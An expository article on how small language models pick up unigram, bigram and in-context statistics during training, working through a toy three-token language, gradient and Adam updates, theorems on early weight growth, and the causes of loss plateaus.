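# How Small Language Models Learn Statistical Structure During Training

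## How a small language model is trained and what can be watched

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a character, a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. No one writes the rules of spelling or grammar into the weights. If a finished model gives u a high probability after q, it learned that pattern through a series of small changes to its weights, and a researcher who saved copies of the model during training can find out when. Much of this research uses toy models, which are small enough, or trained on simple enough data, that researchers can inspect the whole course of their learning.

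Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits a complete language model and its training loop into 200 lines of Python. He describes everything beyond this as "just efficiency." According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the model has 4,192 weights and learns letter by letter from a list of 32,000 names. Commercial systems have billions of weights, but their training on text uses the same basic step.

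### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

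The loss on a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.605. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer.

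### A language of three tokens

An invented language with three tokens, a, b and c, illustrates the loss. The token b follows a with probability 0.8, and c follows a with probability 0.2. The token a always follows b or c. A typical stretch is abababacab. Every second token is an a, so in the long run a makes up 0.5 of the text, b 0.4 and c 0.1.

Those shares are the language's unigram statistics, the frequency of each token regardless of context. Bigram statistics give the frequency of each token after one particular preceding token, and n-gram statistics in general give how often a token follows the n − 1 tokens before it. Here a trigram table, which uses two preceding tokens, would be no better than a bigram table, because the odds after an "a" are the same whichever token came before it.

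One can now work out the best loss open to a model that uses a given amount of this structure.

- Uniform guessing gives each token 1/3, for a loss of ln 3 = 1.099 nats.
- A model that uses frequencies only gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at every position. Its loss is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.943.
- A model that uses bigrams pays nothing at the half of the positions that follow b or c. After an a it pays −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500 on average, so its overall loss is 0.250.

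No model of any size can get its average loss below 0.250, because the choice between b and c is random. The three-token language is a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. For chains with two symbols, *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the lowest loss a one-layer model can reach equals the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains given the current one. If every training text in the three-token language began with a, a model could predict where the a's fall from position alone and reach 0.250 without using the preceding token. The texts therefore have to start at random points in the stream.

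Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, calculated the same series for English letters, leaving out spaces and punctuation. The loss per letter is 4.70 bits (3.26 nats) for uniform guessing, 4.14 bits (2.87 nats) with letter frequencies, 3.56 bits (2.47 nats) with bigrams, and about 3.3 bits (2.29 nats) with trigrams. He trusted the trigram value least because his table omitted trigrams that bridge two words. Bigrams remove only about a quarter of the loss of uniform guessing, compared with about three quarters in the invented language. English also has a great deal of structure beyond bigrams, and Shannon estimated that statistics reaching back as far as 100 letters would reduce the loss to about one bit per letter.

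Comparing a loss curve with such reference values can show what a model has learned. The loss of microgpt starts at about 3.3, which is ln 27, the loss from guessing uniformly over its 27 tokens. The Daily Compress reports a loss of 2.37 after 1,000 steps. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), the loss of a small transformer trained on trigram data plateaued for a long stretch while the model behaved as a bigram estimator, before it began to use the token two places back.

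But models with the same loss can have learned different things. A model of the three-token language could mix the true bigram probabilities, weighted at a little over 11 per cent, with uniform guessing. Its loss would also be 0.943, though it has learned the bigrams only weakly and has not learned the unigram solution. To distinguish it from the frequency-only model, one has to check whether the predicted probabilities after a differ from those after b, as they do in the blended model but not in the frequency-only one.

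### One training step

Training repeats one cycle, often many thousands of times. First, in the forward pass, the program runs a batch of text through the model and computes logits, probabilities and loss. It then computes the prediction error, p − y, where p is the predicted probability of each token and y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. Suppose a half-trained model receives the token a and assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.2 to c. If b comes next, the errors are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, and the loss at that position is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357.

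This difference is the slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit. The loss at one position is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the token that came next, and its derivative with respect to any logit zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ. Raising a logit therefore lowers the loss when the difference is negative and increases it when the difference is positive.

Logits are not stored anywhere in the model; they result from the weights. Backpropagation works backwards from the logits through every operation in the model, using the chain rule of calculus, and yields a gradient for each weight: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. The update then shifts each weight against its gradient:

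new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the researcher chooses. This method is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data. Many language models, including microgpt, instead train with Adam, a variant that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to rescale the step. With Adam, the size of an update is not simply proportional to the current error, which matters when interpreting the updates as evidence.

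### Inside a one-layer transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Makkuva and colleagues describe a single-layer transformer with a short sequence of formulas. The same sequence, with more layers, also describes large models.

The model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. The sum is written xₙ, where n is the position. An attention head brings in information from earlier in the text. It multiplies xₙ by a learned matrix to get a query vector, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including n by two other learned matrices to get a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the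 average by another learned matrix and adds the result to xₙ. The head cannot use positions after n, because the model could then copy the next token instead of predicting it.

The feedforward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually into a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), multiplies back to the original length and adds the result. With aₙᵢ for the attention weights, the two stages are:

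hₙ = xₙ + W_O Σᵢ aₙᵢ W_V xᵢ

rₙ = hₙ + W₂ ReLU(W₁ hₙ)

Finally, an output matrix turns rₙ into logits. In microgpt, the vectors have 16 entries and the model has 4,192 weights: 432 in the token embeddings, 256 in the position vectors, 1,024 in attention, 2,048 in the feedforward part and 432 in the output matrix.

Both formulas use residual connections, which means they add something to the old vector rather than replace it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running sum as a channel, the residual stream, that each component reads from and adds to. Because the stream is a sum, one can ask what each path through the model contributes. Without attention and feedforward parts, only the embedding and the output matrix remain, and the best such a model can do is reproduce the bigram statistics. For the three-token language, this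 model amounts to a table of nine logits, one for each ordered pair of tokens. Training can bring its loss arbitrarily close to 0.250 but never exactly there, since a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite difference between logits. An attention head adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns that combine the current token with one earlier token, not necessarily the adjacent one.

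The recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes at each step from the previous hidden state and the embedding of the new token. It computes the logits from the hidden state. Earlier text can affect a prediction only through this vector, whereas an attention head can access each earlier position directly. Elman was tracing hidden states through a sentence in 1991, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Research on how these states change during training came much later. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) presented their work on recurrent models as the first of its kind for neural language models, and found that the models learned parts of speech earlier than topic.

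### What a researcher can record

Every quantity in the training cycle is a number in a computer's memory, and a researcher can in principle save any of them.

| Record | Contents | What one can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Next-token probabilities after chosen contexts; samples of generated text | Which statistics do the predictions match at this step? |
| Loss | The average over held-out text, or values for single tokens | When did prediction improve, and on which tokens? |
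| Representations | Embeddings, hidden states, other internal vectors | Which tokens and contexts lie close together, and what information is present at a given point? |
| Weights | All parameters at one step, saved as a checkpoint | Which component produces a behaviour, and what does the model lose without it? |
| Updates | The change in each weight at one step, or the gradient behind it | Which examples and errors moved the weights, and in which direction? |

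A checkpoint is the most useful thing to keep, because researchers can later use it to recompute the model's outputs, loss and representations. They cannot recover the individual updates, because the difference between two checkpoints a thousand steps apart shows only the net change and omits any changes that cancelled out in between.

*Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) describes software that saves, at chosen intervals, the model's weights, its activations (the internal vectors that a given text produces), the gradients, the batch of text used to compute them, and evaluation results. It can also take activations from the same batch each time, so that differences between checkpoints reflect changes in the model rather than the text. A companion program computes summary measures, including how many dimensions a matrix effectively uses and how similar the activations are at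 two points in training.

Comparing the raw coordinates of internal vectors is risky, so researchers often use similarity measures that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) may therefore hold the same information in different coordinates. Barez and colleagues describe a related difficulty within a single run, where a probe (a small classifier that reads information off the internal vectors) fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another.

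### Why follow the learning, and why in a small model

Examining a finished model of the three-token language, with its loss near 0.250, does not reveal whether it learned the frequencies first or went straight to the bigrams. The same problem arises in richer models. Barez and colleagues report an argument by Saphra that someone who studies only the final checkpoint may misjudge what a structure is for or where it came from. Their survey adds that different components can take over an algorithm while the behaviour stays the same, and that some abilities appear during training and are gone by the end. If an ability can arrive abruptly, tests on an intermediate checkpoint also offer limited assurance about the final model.

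According to the same survey, researchers still typically measure how far a mechanism has developed by analysing it in the finished model first and then going back through the earlier checkpoints. A partly formed mechanism is hard to recognise without knowing what the complete one looks like.

Small models make it practical to save many checkpoints and repeat training runs. A checkpoint of microgpt takes about 17 kilobytes at four bytes per weight, so a researcher could keep one for every step. The largest model that Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained, pico-large, has 570 million weights, or about 2.3 gigabytes per checkpoint, and saving a copy after each of its 125,000 steps would take about 285 terabytes. Training it took 7,465 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, which discourages repeating the run with ten different seeds. By contrast, the models in *Developmental approach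 reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) have one layer, one attention head and embeddings of four numbers. The researchers trained one of them for 150,000 iterations and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They fixed the number of iterations in advance instead of stopping when performance on held-out data was best, because they wanted to see the trajectory.

With invented data, the researcher also knows the correct probability after every context and can measure exactly how far off the model is. But such data are much simpler than real language. Only four bigrams ever occur in the three-token language, whereas *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports about 130 million distinct bigrams in a large web corpus. These are still only about 5 per cent of the possible pairs in its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Bigrams also matter in full-sized transformer language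 models. *Bigram Subnetworks* identifies sets of weights in these models, less than 0.2 per cent of the total and mostly in the first feedforward layer, that were both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction.

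## What the first weight updates write into the model

A language model whose logits all start at zero gives every token the same probability in every context. We can calculate its first weight update by hand, and the result is a table of statistics that we could also get by counting tokens in the training text. Later updates are harder to calculate because each depends on the ones before it, but at first they mostly add more of the same statistics.

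### From the prediction error to the output matrix

The slope of the loss with respect to a logit zᵢ is the prediction error, pᵢ − yᵢ. The loss is ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the token that came next. Differentiating the first term gives the softmax probability pᵢ, and differentiating the second gives −yᵢ.

The output matrix U turns the final vector r at a position into logits: zᵢ = Σₖ rₖUₖᵢ. Changing the weight Uₖᵢ by some amount changes zᵢ by rₖ times that amount, so the gradient for this weight is rₖ(pᵢ − yᵢ). These gradients form the outer product of r and p − y, a matrix that contains each entry of r multiplied by each entry of p − y. Gradient descent subtracts η times the average of these matrices over the batch from U.

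An update from one example also changes the logits at other positions, by −η(r · r′)(p − y) where the final vector is r′. It therefore shifts the logits in the same direction at positions with similar vectors and leaves them unchanged where r′ is perpendicular to r. Researchers who treat weight matrices as associative memories start from the same outer product.

In the simplest model of the three-token language, r is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 elsewhere. U is then the table of nine logits, with one row per current token, and an example changes only the row of its own current token. At the start every p is 1/3. Averaged over a long text, the first update is:

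| Current token | Share of the text | True probabilities of a, b, c next | Change in the token's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | η(−0.167, 0.233, −0.067) |
| b | 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | η(0.267, −0.133, −0.133) |
| c | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | η(0.067, −0.033, −0.033) |

Each change is the true probability minus 1/3, multiplied by the current token's share of the text. For b after a, that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.333) = 0.233. The update consists of bigram statistics, centred so that each row sums to zero and weighted by the current token's frequency.

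The weighting makes rare contexts slow to learn. Rows b and c should end up the same, since a always follows both tokens, but row c moves a quarter as far because c is a quarter as common. With η = 1, the probability of a rises from 0.333 to 0.427 after b, but only to 0.356 after c.

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) follow this effect throughout training. They replace cross-entropy with the squared difference between the model's output and the outcome, which makes the equations solvable. Each step then multiplies the remaining error in a row by 1 − ηπ, where π is the frequency of the row's token. They set η to one over the frequency of the most common token, which would be 2 in the three-token language. Row a would then be correct after one step, while row b would keep 20 per cent of its error at each step and row c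 80 per cent. The error would fall below 1 per cent of its initial size after 3 steps for row b and 21 for row c.

Real vocabularies are far more uneven. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Many words are therefore individually rare but together make up much of the text. For such data, Kunstner and Bach prove that the number of gradient descent steps needed to cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. By this rule, removing 90 per cent of the excess loss takes about 23 times as many steps with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as with one of 1,000. The proof assumes that the tokens following any given token also obey Zipf's law, which is only roughly true. Even so, the predicted curve came close to the measured one when Kunstner and Bach fitted a 32,000-token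 bigram model to OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

### Why token frequencies can come first

Some models add a bias to the logits, which is one learned number per token that is the same in every context. Its gradient is the average of p − y over all positions, so the first update to the bias is the sum of the three rows in the table, η(0.167, 0.067, −0.233). The numbers in parentheses are the token frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each minus 1/3.

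Every position in the text contributes to the bias, but only a tenth contribute to row c. After one step, the logits after c (row plus bias) are η(0.233, 0.033, −0.267), and most of the rise for a comes from the bias. With η = 1, the probability of b after c rises from 0.333 to 0.338, although b never follows c, and later updates to row c have to undo this. In a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, where few tokens account for more than a few per cent of the text, the bias changes much faster than nearly every row, so the predictions approach the unigram frequencies before they differ much between contexts.

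A model without a bias, such as microgpt, can behave similarly if its final vectors share a component. The product r · r′ then tends to be positive even for unrelated contexts, so errors anywhere in the text push all predictions towards the overall frequencies. With one-hot vectors and no bias, different contexts share no component, and the first update moves predictions towards bigram frequencies instead. Whether a model learns overall frequencies first therefore depends partly on its design.

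### How the error reaches an attention head

An attention head lies further from the loss, so the error has to pass back through the output matrix to get there. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradients for a single head whose output goes directly to the logits. The error that arrives at the head at position n is

uₙ = U(pₙ − yₙ)

The loss falls if the head's output moves in the direction −uₙ. That output is an average of the value vectors vᵢ, with attention weights aₙᵢ, so the gradient for one value vector is

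∂L/∂vᵢ = Σₙ aₙᵢ uₙ

A value vector moves against the errors of the positions that attend to it, and those that attend to it most have the most influence.

The attention weights come from scores sₙᵢ through a softmax. Let bₙᵢ = uₙ · vᵢ, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if aₙᵢ alone increased. The gradient for the score is

∂L/∂sₙᵢ = aₙᵢ(bₙᵢ − Σⱼ aₙⱼbₙⱼ)

The sum is the average of b under the current attention weights. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions, with b = −0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The average is −0.1, and the score gradients are −0.15 and 0.15. Gradient descent would raise the first score by 0.15η and lower the second by the same amount. If both values helped equally, neither score would change, however large the error. The score gradients then pass to the queries and keys. The query at n moves towards the keys of positions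 whose values helped more than average and away from the other keys. The first group of keys also moves towards the query, and the others move away from it.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the two rules reinforce each other. A position with a helpful value gets more attention. Its value then responds more strongly to the errors of the positions attending to it, which makes it more helpful still. In a simulation with five positions and three classes, attention concentrated on a few positions within about 100 steps. The targets were random, so there was no regularity to learn, and the simulation shows only the feedback.

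Their second simulation used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol tended to repeat. Raising the learning rate for the value weights from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss after 1,000 steps from 2.058 to 1.970, averaged over five seeds. Uniform guessing over eight symbols gives a loss of ln 8 = 2.079, so the model with the lower rate had learned very little. No run used the higher rate for all weights, so it is hard to tell how much the value weights in particular were slowing training. The formulas are exact for this simplified head, but using them to predict the course of training requires small steps of plain gradient descent.

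### The order in which the matrices grow

If all the weights start at zero, these gradients cannot all take effect at once. The values don't change while U is zero, because uₙ is then zero, and the scores don't change while the values are zero, because every b is then zero. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about the weights of a whole model trained on natural text.

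Their transformer has attention layers, residual connections and learned weights for relative position, but no feedforward layers. It represents tokens as one-hot vectors instead of learned embeddings, so every matrix has one row and one column per vocabulary token, and we can read each entry as an association between two tokens. A single matrix W replaces the query and key matrices, and each layer has a value matrix V. All layers train together by gradient descent on the full dataset, starting from weights at or very near zero.

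The theorem expresses the early weights through three sets of corpus statistics, which Im and colleagues call mappings.

The bigram mapping B has the entries

Bᵢⱼ = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|

where P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j | i) is the probability that j follows i, and |V| is the vocabulary size. For the three-token language, B is the table of first updates above without the factor η. In TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, the tokens most strongly linked to "red" include "ball", "car", "dress" and "truck".

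The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, compares tokens by what comes before them. Two tokens get a high entry if they are frequent and tend to follow the same tokens. In the three-token language, b and c both follow only a, so their entry is slightly positive (0.003), while the entry for a and b is −0.077. In TinyStories, "happy" has high entries with "sad", "excited" and "scared". These words fill the same place in a sentence but need not mean the same thing.

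The context mapping Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in a text when a given token comes next, again after centring. For "fish", the linked words include "pond", "lake" and "water". Φ becomes informative when texts have topics. In a long text from the three-token language, the mix of earlier tokens is nearly the same whatever comes next, so Φ would contain little beyond token frequencies.

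After s steps with learning rate η, the leading terms of the weights are:

- output matrix: U ≈ sη B
- value matrix in every layer: V ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² ΦᵀBᵀ
- attention matrix in every layer: W ≈ c(s)η⁴ Q, where c(s) is close to s⁴/8 once s is large

Q combines the three mappings. Its entry for a pair of tokens reflects how well one token's appearance earlier in the text predicts what will follow the other. The weights for relative position grow at the same rate as W, based on a similar statistic about distances.

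The powers of sη follow from the gradients. At first the gradient for the output matrix U is nearly constant, so U grows in proportion to sη. The gradient for V contains U as a factor, so it grows linearly with the number of steps, and the updates to V add up to about s²η²/2. The gradient for W contains both U and V, so it grows as s³η³/2, and the updates to W add up to about s⁴η⁴/8.

When training starts from exactly zero, only U changes at the first step. V starts changing at the second step and W at the third. After that, all three keep changing but differ in size. When sη = 0.01, the three coefficients are 0.01, 0.00005 and about 0.000000001. Bigram statistics dominate the early predictions, broader context contributes a little through the values, and attention stays almost uniform over the earlier tokens. The growth is smooth, so explaining a plateau requires additional theory. All the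 layers also start with the same leading terms, so any specialization among them has to develop later.

### How long the match lasts

The theorem holds only when sη is at most the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L), where T is the sequence length and L is the number of layers. It also requires L to be at most √T/4, so a model with three layers needs sequences of at least 144 tokens. With L = 3 and T = 144, the two limits are about 0.052 and 0.028, so the theorem holds only up to about sη = 0.028.

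Predictions are still almost uniform at that point. The bounds in the proof imply that no token can be more than about 5 per cent more likely than any other. The effect is much smaller in ordinary text. If a word makes up 5 per cent of the text and another word follows it half the time, the leading term has raised the second word's logit by about 0.0007.

The theorem also allows for errors, and its bound on the error in the attention matrix is large. At sη = 0.028, the permitted error in U is 3s²η², about 8 per cent of its leading coefficient. For V it is 12s³η³, two thirds of the leading coefficient, and for W it is 13s⁵η⁵T, about 400 times the leading coefficient. These are worst-case bounds, and the real errors may be far smaller, but the proof alone does not establish that the attention matrix resembles Q at the end of the window.

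The evidence for a longer match therefore comes from experiments. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. They compared each learned matrix with its leading term by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in overall scale and 0 when their patterns of entries are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest similarities over 100 passes through the data were 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix.

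Those runs went far beyond the guaranteed window, which covered only the first five steps. One pass through the 65,536 training sequences, in batches of 2,048, took 32 steps. By the end, sη had reached 16. Even so, the leading term would have raised the logit of a bigram that makes up 1 per cent of the text by only 0.16. Much of this near-perfect agreement was therefore measured while the model's predictions were still close to uniform.

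The run with a learning rate of 0.05 is a harder test because the window ends before the first step is complete. All the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. Over the same period, the loss fell from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. By then the model had learned a good deal, but the early statistics were still easy to recognise in its weights. Cosine similarity does not measure scale, so neither run tests the predicted growth rates of s, s² and s⁴. A separate model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, some of them pieces of words, gave similarities above 0.997 over 10 passes at the lower learning rate.

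Im and colleagues also took the model trained at 0.05, removed the part of each matrix that lay along its leading term, and measured the loss again.

| Matrix altered | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Attention, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Removing the bigram part of the output matrix made the model worse than uniform guessing, but removing the predicted part of an attention matrix hardly changed the loss. This fits the theorem's order of sizes. So the associations in the attention matrices, though detectable in the weights, made almost no difference to the model's predictions.

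Im and colleagues also tested a model closer to normal practice, Pythia-1.4B, a transformer with 1.4 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Its feedforward parts, multiple attention heads per layer and learned embeddings prevent an entry-by-entry comparison of its matrices with the theory. Instead, they fed in single tokens, measured which tokens the model associated with one another, and compared that pattern with the one their leading terms predict from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText. In the checkpoints they examined, up to step 512, agreement was strong early on in every layer for the token representations and in every layer except the first for attention. It then declined gradually, beginning with the earlier layers. Individual heads diverged from one another sooner in a middle layer (the 13th of 24) than in the 2nd or the last.

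This suggests that the theorem's simplifications do not remove the early pattern, but the test is indirect because it compares summaries of token relations at saved checkpoints. Experiments that record the updates themselves show more directly how the weights reached those states.

### What Adam changes

All the calculations so far use plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient changes by a small amount. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step both averages come from a single gradient, so the ratio is +1 or −1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by about the same amount, η.

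In the three-token language, row a changes by η(−1, 1, −1), and rows b and c both change by η(1, −1, −1). The row for the rare token c now changes as fast as the row for b. But the first update no longer contains the bigram statistics, only their signs. After a, the logits of a and c fall by the same amount, although c comes next one-fifth of the time and a never does, so later steps have to recover that difference.

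The bias also loses most of its head start. It changes by η(1, 1, −1), no further than any single row. After c, the bias raises b by exactly as much as row c lowers it, whereas plain gradient descent left b slightly higher than where it began.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in full-sized experiments that the loss on infrequent words falls more slowly than the loss on frequent ones under gradient descent, and that Adam is less sensitive to the imbalance. They reproduced the effect in transformers, image classifiers and linear models, which suggests that the uneven frequencies cause it, rather than anything specific to language or attention.

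Kunstner and Bach analyse sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. On data that follow Zipf's law, with a well-chosen step size, the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplies the steps by a little under 6, compared with about 23 for gradient descent. They estimate that sign descent is roughly a hundred times faster than gradient descent for vocabularies of the usual size. But when rare tokens make up a much smaller share of the text than they do under Zipf's law, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

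Adam should also make the order of growth less pronounced than in the theorem of Im and colleagues, which covers only gradient descent. Under gradient descent, the value and attention matrices lag behind because their early gradients are tiny, but Adam's step size depends much less on gradient size. If all weights start at exactly zero, the output matrix must still move first, since the other gradients are zero until it does. But two steps later, the attention weights could be taking steps nearly as large as those of the output weights, unless their gradients were so small that the constant in Adam's denominator dominated.

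## Why learning can come in plateaus and sudden drops

During a plateau, a model's loss hardly falls for many steps, and often it then drops sharply. A weight matrix hardly changes while the other matrices in its gradient are small. The theorem of Im and colleagues builds on this fact but describes only smooth growth, while other theories build on it to explain plateaus.

### Strong patterns first

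Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe how a deep linear network trains. In its simplest form, this network multiplies the input by one matrix and the result by a second, with no softmax or ReLU. The two matrices can compute only what a single matrix could, but their learning curve is very different.

The data enter the equations through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode links a weighted group of inputs to a weighted group of outputs, and its strength s (the singular value) measures how much of the table it accounts for. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties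 of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode covers the properties that all four items share. The next separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

For each mode, the network has one effective weight a leading into the hidden layer and another, b, leading out of it. Their product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. If the loss is the squared error, gradient descent gives

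τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is training time and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u produces the plateau, since a mode that starts near zero can hardly grow. Growth speeds up as u rises and slows again as the error runs out, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at

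t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001, and let τ = 1.

| Strength of the mode | 10 per cent learned | Half learned | 90 per cent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The strong mode is almost complete by t = 1.31, but the weak one has barely begun at t = 2.35. The loss, ½Σ(s − u)², falls from about 8.5 at the start and stays close to 0.5 between these two times.

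With a single matrix, the growth rate has no factor u, and every mode that starts near zero reaches half its strength at about t = 0.69. Adding layers makes the wait longer. With three matrices, the growth rate becomes 3u^(4/3)(s − u)/τ, which is about 15 per cent of the two-matrix rate at u = 0.001.

Learning in stages can also make some predictions worse for a while. In the network that learns about animals and plants, the prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. The shared mode and the animal mode both increase it, and the mode that separates canary from salmon later corrects it. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with a single matrix never makes this kind of error.

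The exact solution requires squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, a small learning rate, and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The modes must also start in a balanced state in which they do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights still followed the predicted curves closely, as did a nonlinear network trained on the same 32 invented items. They warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. Later experiments on invented languages test the predicted order in transformers.

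The theory applies to the three-token language if the simplest model is given a hidden layer and each token's one-hot vector is divided by the square root of the token's frequency, which satisfies the condition on the inputs. The correlations then contain two modes. The first links b and c to a as the next token, with strength 0.707, and the second links a to b or c as the next token, with strength 0.583. Starting from 0.001, they reach half strength at t = 4.64 and t = 5.46. Each takes more than three units of time to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength, so the two rises overlap and the loss shows no plateau between them.

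Neither mode consists of the overall token frequencies, also called unigram statistics. But if the next token did not depend on the current one, the table would have only one mode, which would contain those frequencies. When the current token has only a weak influence on the next, the strongest mode is therefore close to the unigram statistics, and the network learns it first.

### Why the gradient can vanish before the model is right

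Deep linear networks have no attention, so their theory does not cover how a transformer learns to use tokens further back. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* addresses this with a task in which every sequence has its own table of n-gram probabilities. Memorising one table does not help, so the model has to rely on in-context statistics, which are the regularities of the current sequence.

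A k-gram estimator obtains them by counting. It looks for earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens also occurred and records what came next. For the sequence cbaabcab, the predictions are:

- The unigram estimator gives a and b a probability of 3/8 each, and c 1/4.
- The bigram estimator looks at the two earlier b's. One preceded an a and the other a c, so each of these gets 1/2.
- The trigram estimator finds one earlier ab, followed by c, and gives c a probability of 1.

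The researchers construct a two-layer transformer that does this count. In the first layer, head h copies the token h places back, so every position holds a list of its own token and the ones before it. The second layer has one head, which compares the tokens just before each earlier position with the latest tokens of the sequence. Each match adds a constant c to that position's attention score. When c is large, nearly all the attention goes to positions where all the compared tokens match, and the predicted probability of each token is its share of those positions. With n − 1 working first-layer heads, the model is an n-gram estimator. Setting the value matrices of the heads beyond the first k − 1 to zero, along with the second-layer weights that read from them, turns it into a k-gram estimator.

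At such a solution the gradient is almost zero, even though the predictions are still wrong. Suppose that c follows ab and a follows cb, but the model uses only the b. It predicts a mixture of a and c, so it gives too little probability to c after ab and to a after cb. These two errors push any weight that responds only to the b in opposite directions, and they cancel on average. To separate the cases, the model would need the head that is switched off. But that head gets no gradient while the second layer doesn't use its output, and the second layer gets no gradient for using that output while it is zero, as with a and b in the linear network.

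The proof holds in an idealised limit. One part of the gradient depends on how far the counts differ from the true probabilities, and it disappears only for infinitely long sequences. The bound on the other part is proportional to T√c e^(−c), where T is the sequence length, and it disappears as the weights grow without limit. This second condition is mild, because for T = 32 the expression falls from 0.48 at c = 5 to about 0.005 at c = 10. The model is also simplified. It has no feedforward part, its first-layer attention depends only on position, and its second-layer value matrix is fixed.

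The theorem describes places where training would slow down, but it does not establish that training reaches them, how long it stays there or in what order it visits them. Under some assumptions, an estimator that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary, so the theorem alone cannot explain why a model would use the adjacent token first. The researchers suggest that training escapes through curvature in the loss or noise from the random batches, but they do not analyse the escape.

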